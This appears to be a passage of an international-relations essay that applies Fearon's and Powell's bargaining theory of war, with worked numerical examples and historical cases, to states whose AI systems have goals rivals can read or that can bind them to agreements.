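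Readable AI goals would probably have helped here. If an AI system had decided Japanese policy and the Russians could have read its goals, they would have learned that Japan would fight unless Russia compromised. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, so they might well have made an offer.

Fearon's other reason is a *commitment problem*. The two states can find a deal both prefer to war, but one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make it keep its word. In these cases he assumes that states "understand each other's motivations perfectly", so knowing more about intentions cannot help.

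Suppose A and B dispute a strait whose tolls will be worth 100 over the next two years and 900 after that. Because A's forces are growing fast, B's probability of winning a war is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.2 in two years. A war costs each side 100, and the winner keeps the strait for good. Both governments know all of this.

| | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 | 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 |
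| Peace, with A free to change the terms | at most 100 + 80 = 180 | at least 820 |
| Peace, with B taking all the tolls for two years and half of them afterwards | 100 + 450 = 550 | 450 |

The 80 in the second row is what B could expect from a war in two years (0.2 × 900 − 100). Once A is stronger, it can offer B a share worth 80, and B will do no better by fighting. Even if A gives B every toll until then, peace is worth only 180 to B, while war now is worth 500, so B attacks.

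Both states would prefer the deal in the last row to a war. But in two years A could keep 820 of the remaining 900 instead of 450, and no court would stop it. B can work this out today, so A's promise of half the tolls is worthless to B.

This example assumes that A makes a final offer, which B must either accept or reject by fighting. A better bargaining position for B would not prevent war. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state will never accept less than it could get by fighting. In two years A could get 620 that way (0.8 × 900 − 100), so even if B could commit to fighting over any poor offer, it could get at most 280. That would give B 380 in total, still less than 500.

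The faster A rises, the harder it is for A to buy peace. Powell concludes that war can result when power shifts by a large amount in a short time, because the rising state then has little time to compensate its rival. If half of the 1,000 fell due before A pulled ahead, A could hand over that 500 at once, and B would have no reason to attack.

B's reason for attacking also differs from the one in most accounts of the security dilemma. B fears the bad terms it will have to accept in peacetime, rather than a later attack by A. Fearon gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Nobody in Washington thought Iraq would invade the United States after taking Kuwait and perhaps Saudi Arabia, but Iraq would have had great influence over the price of oil. Washington could see that danger without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions, since prices tend to rise when fewer sellers compete.

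The same logic made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. They thought Russia was growing stronger and would soon be able to push harder in the Balkans, where it could weaken Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too hard to enforce to be worth making. He also doubts that fear of Russia's rise could have caused the war without other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about how far the other would go.

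Knowing each other's intentions would not stop states from competing for arms either. If B could buy enough missiles to raise its later chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3, A would have to offer B 170 instead of 80. B would therefore pay up to 90 for the missiles, even though it knows exactly what A wants and does not expect to use them.

Surprise attacks can create a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Each knows the other's preferences, but without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. If A and B had a dispute worth 1,000 and war cost each of them 100, no division would keep the peace if attacking first, rather than second, raised a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps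 negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

Fearon thinks few governments have been in exactly this position. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been at peace for years while holding the same weapons. He expects that a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle than causes a war by itself.

A territorial dispute is harder to settle when holding the territory makes a state stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny Finnish islands, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. This problem can cause a war between fully informed states only if a small concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance of power sharply. In Powell's version of the model, if war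 destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the pass must raise its holder's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

### Legibility and commitment

Suppose an AI system runs A's policy on the strait, and B's experts correctly conclude that its goal is to get good terms for A without needless wars. The goal is not aggressive, but B can infer from it that in two years the system will offer B a share worth 80, so B attacks. More inspections would only make B more certain of that future offer.

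The example separates two properties a state's AI might have. *Legibility* means others can see what the system aims at. *Commitment* means the system will keep to a course even when its owner would later gain by abandoning it.

| | A can change the terms later | A has bound itself to give B half |
|---|---|---|
| **B can read A's system** | B knows it will get 80 and attacks | B knows it will get 450 and waits |
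| **B cannot read it** | B expects to get 80 and attacks | B does not know that the promise is binding and attacks |

Peace holds only if B can verify A's commitment and A cannot undo it. If A gave control of the strait to an AI system whose goal was to leave B half the tolls, as in the earlier case of an AI bound to refrain, B could read the goal and wait instead of attacking. The goal would have to survive retraining, or A could remove it as soon as A was strong enough.

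*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* draws a related distinction, warning that a rival who can interpret a system's decisions may still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular bargain. It also describes commitments that do not require reading anyone's mind. A device that responds to events in a simple, predictable way can bind its owner, provided others can see how it works. For the strait, an automatic payment system might be enough. B would not need to know what A's leaders wanted, as long as they could not interfere with the payments.

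Goldstein also treats the two problems separately. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's theory to study a possible war between people and AI systems. Goldstein classes the difficulty of interpreting AI systems as an information failure and rapid growth in their power as a commitment problem. To address the information failure, he recommends better measurement of what AI systems can do, and AI systems that analyse information more as people do. To address the commitment problem, he recommends capping increases in their capabilities.

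Patell and Guest also say that the remedy depends on the cause. If rivals would attack only because they misjudge American aims, better information is enough. If the United States would have a reason to break its promises once it became stronger, it has to change its future choices. These remedies overlap a little, because a public promise gives information and is also embarrassing to break.

They use the term *power shift problem* for the difficulty of doing this when a state is about to become much stronger. Evidence about how A behaves now may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far fewer constraints, and a penalty that matters to A now may not matter then. This differs from type shift because A's aims need not change. In the example, A wants good terms throughout, and only its ability to get them grows.

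If A agrees to leave B 450 of the later tolls, it can gain 370 by going back on its word and offering 80. A penalty would have to exceed 370 to deter this, and the loss would still have to be worth that much to A after its rise. Patell and Guest warn that AI could make a country so rich that a large sum by today's standards would seem trivial.

Damage to its reputation is probably too weak a penalty to stop a state from breaking its promises. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Other governments normally punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with overwhelming power might hardly need their cooperation.

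They suggest placing assets in *escrow*, where an independent party holds them and keeps or destroys them if the owner breaks its word. For example, the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A state strong enough to defeat its rival might also be strong enough to take its chips back, but it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking one of them.

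A could also limit its own rise. Fearon notes that a growing state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of *compensation* this way. When one power gained territory, it was expected to let others gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. In the strait example, B will wait if its later chance of winning stays above about 56%. If A limited its growth to keep B's chance at that level, A would get about 500 in all, compared with 300 from a war now. A would still need to convince B that the limit would last.

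### When the readable goal is hostile

The inspectors may also find that A's goal is hostile. Two governments that had hoped their quarrel was a misunderstanding would then know that they wanted incompatible things.

Powell argues that learning about a rival can make war more likely, citing Britain in the 1930s. In 1938 Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought that Germany's annexation of Austria might be the first step in an expansion eastwards. While British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims, they made concessions. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they grew more confident that they could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

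Certainty about Hitler's hostile aims would not have produced peace. If the British had known his aims a year earlier, they might have fought sooner. That could have been better for them, since Germany would not yet have had the Czech arms factories, though historians still argue about whether Britain and France were ready.

How reading goals changes the number of wars depends on what B would do if it couldn't read them. In the earlier preventive-war example, B attacks if it sees more than a 10% risk of a later defeat. In the table's hypothetical case, B faces 100 states like A, and its experts can read every goal correctly.

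| Hostile states among the 100 | B attacks without reading their goals | B attacks after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | all 100 | 12 |
| 8 | none | 8 |

When 12 of the 100 states are hostile, reading their intentions prevents 88 needless wars. When eight are hostile, it adds eight preventive wars, but B is much better off because it would otherwise have lost to all eight later. Peaceful states gain in the first case and lose nothing in the second. A hostile government that expected this would have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out.

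Hostility that both sides know about can also make peace expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried, in a letter to his secretary of state, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. Powell points out that Eisenhower apparently thought deterrence would work but worried about paying for it forever. Suppose a state spends 30 a year on deterrence and could end the threat with a war that costs 300. Fighting would save money if the state expected the hostility to last more than ten years. A government that had read an unchanging hostile goal in its rival's AI would have little reason to expect the hostility to end sooner.

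Readable goals also make threats more effective. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, credible commitments and transparency can stabilise mutually beneficial agreements but also make threats more efficient. If A says it will fight unless B gives up the strait, B may suspect a bluff and refuse. But if B can read that A's system really will fight, B may give way, and A would gain the strait without a war.

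A weak state has the most to lose from readable goals, because its bargaining position often depends on its rival's uncertainty. B might say that it would fight over any cut in its share of the tolls, and A might half believe it and offer 200 to be safe. If A can read that B's system would settle for 80, it has no reason to offer more. B may therefore prefer a system whose goals nobody can read, even if it has no hostile plans. This gives peaceful governments a reason to refuse inspection even when they have no military secrets to protect.

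### How much each kind of realist would lose

Realist theories that rely on uncertainty about intentions would be weakened the most. Rosato's claim that great powers can rarely be confident of each other's benign intentions would be false, and Mearsheimer would no longer have a general reason for every great power to fear every other. He could still explain many rivalries by shifts in power, but he would have to show why a particular pair of states could not make a lasting deal, so his theory would predict competition between only some great powers.

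Tang argues in *Fear in International Politics* that theorists take only two basic positions on how states should deal with uncertainty about others' intentions, and that neither follows from the theorists' other assumptions. Offensive realists hold that a state should assume the worst. Most other theorists hold that a state should not always assume the worst and can take steps to reduce the uncertainty. Readable AI goals would make the offensive realists' position much harder to defend.

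Defensive realists would have to give up much less. Glaser already makes a state's best policy depend partly on what it knows about its rival's motive, so verified AI goals would only improve one of his theory's inputs. The theory would then predict more restraint between security seekers and harder competition with states found to be greedy.

Waltz's realism would be the least affected because it rests on anarchy and the distribution of power. Waltz (2000) argued that big changes in weapons, and in the number of great powers, had not transformed the international system. He said competition among several great powers is more complicated than competition between two because of uncertainty about their capabilities and about how well their alliances would hold together. A government that could read an ally's goals might learn whether the ally would fight, but it would still be uncertain about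 the ally's capabilities.

AI systems that bind states to their agreements could threaten Waltz's theory more than readable ones, because they could change anarchy itself. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a shared system, far more capable than the parties it serves, that would check whether they meant to keep their agreements. Unless it could also punish violations, A and B would still have nobody to stop a state that broke its word. With that power, it would be close to the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lacked, at least for the agreements A and B let it enforce.
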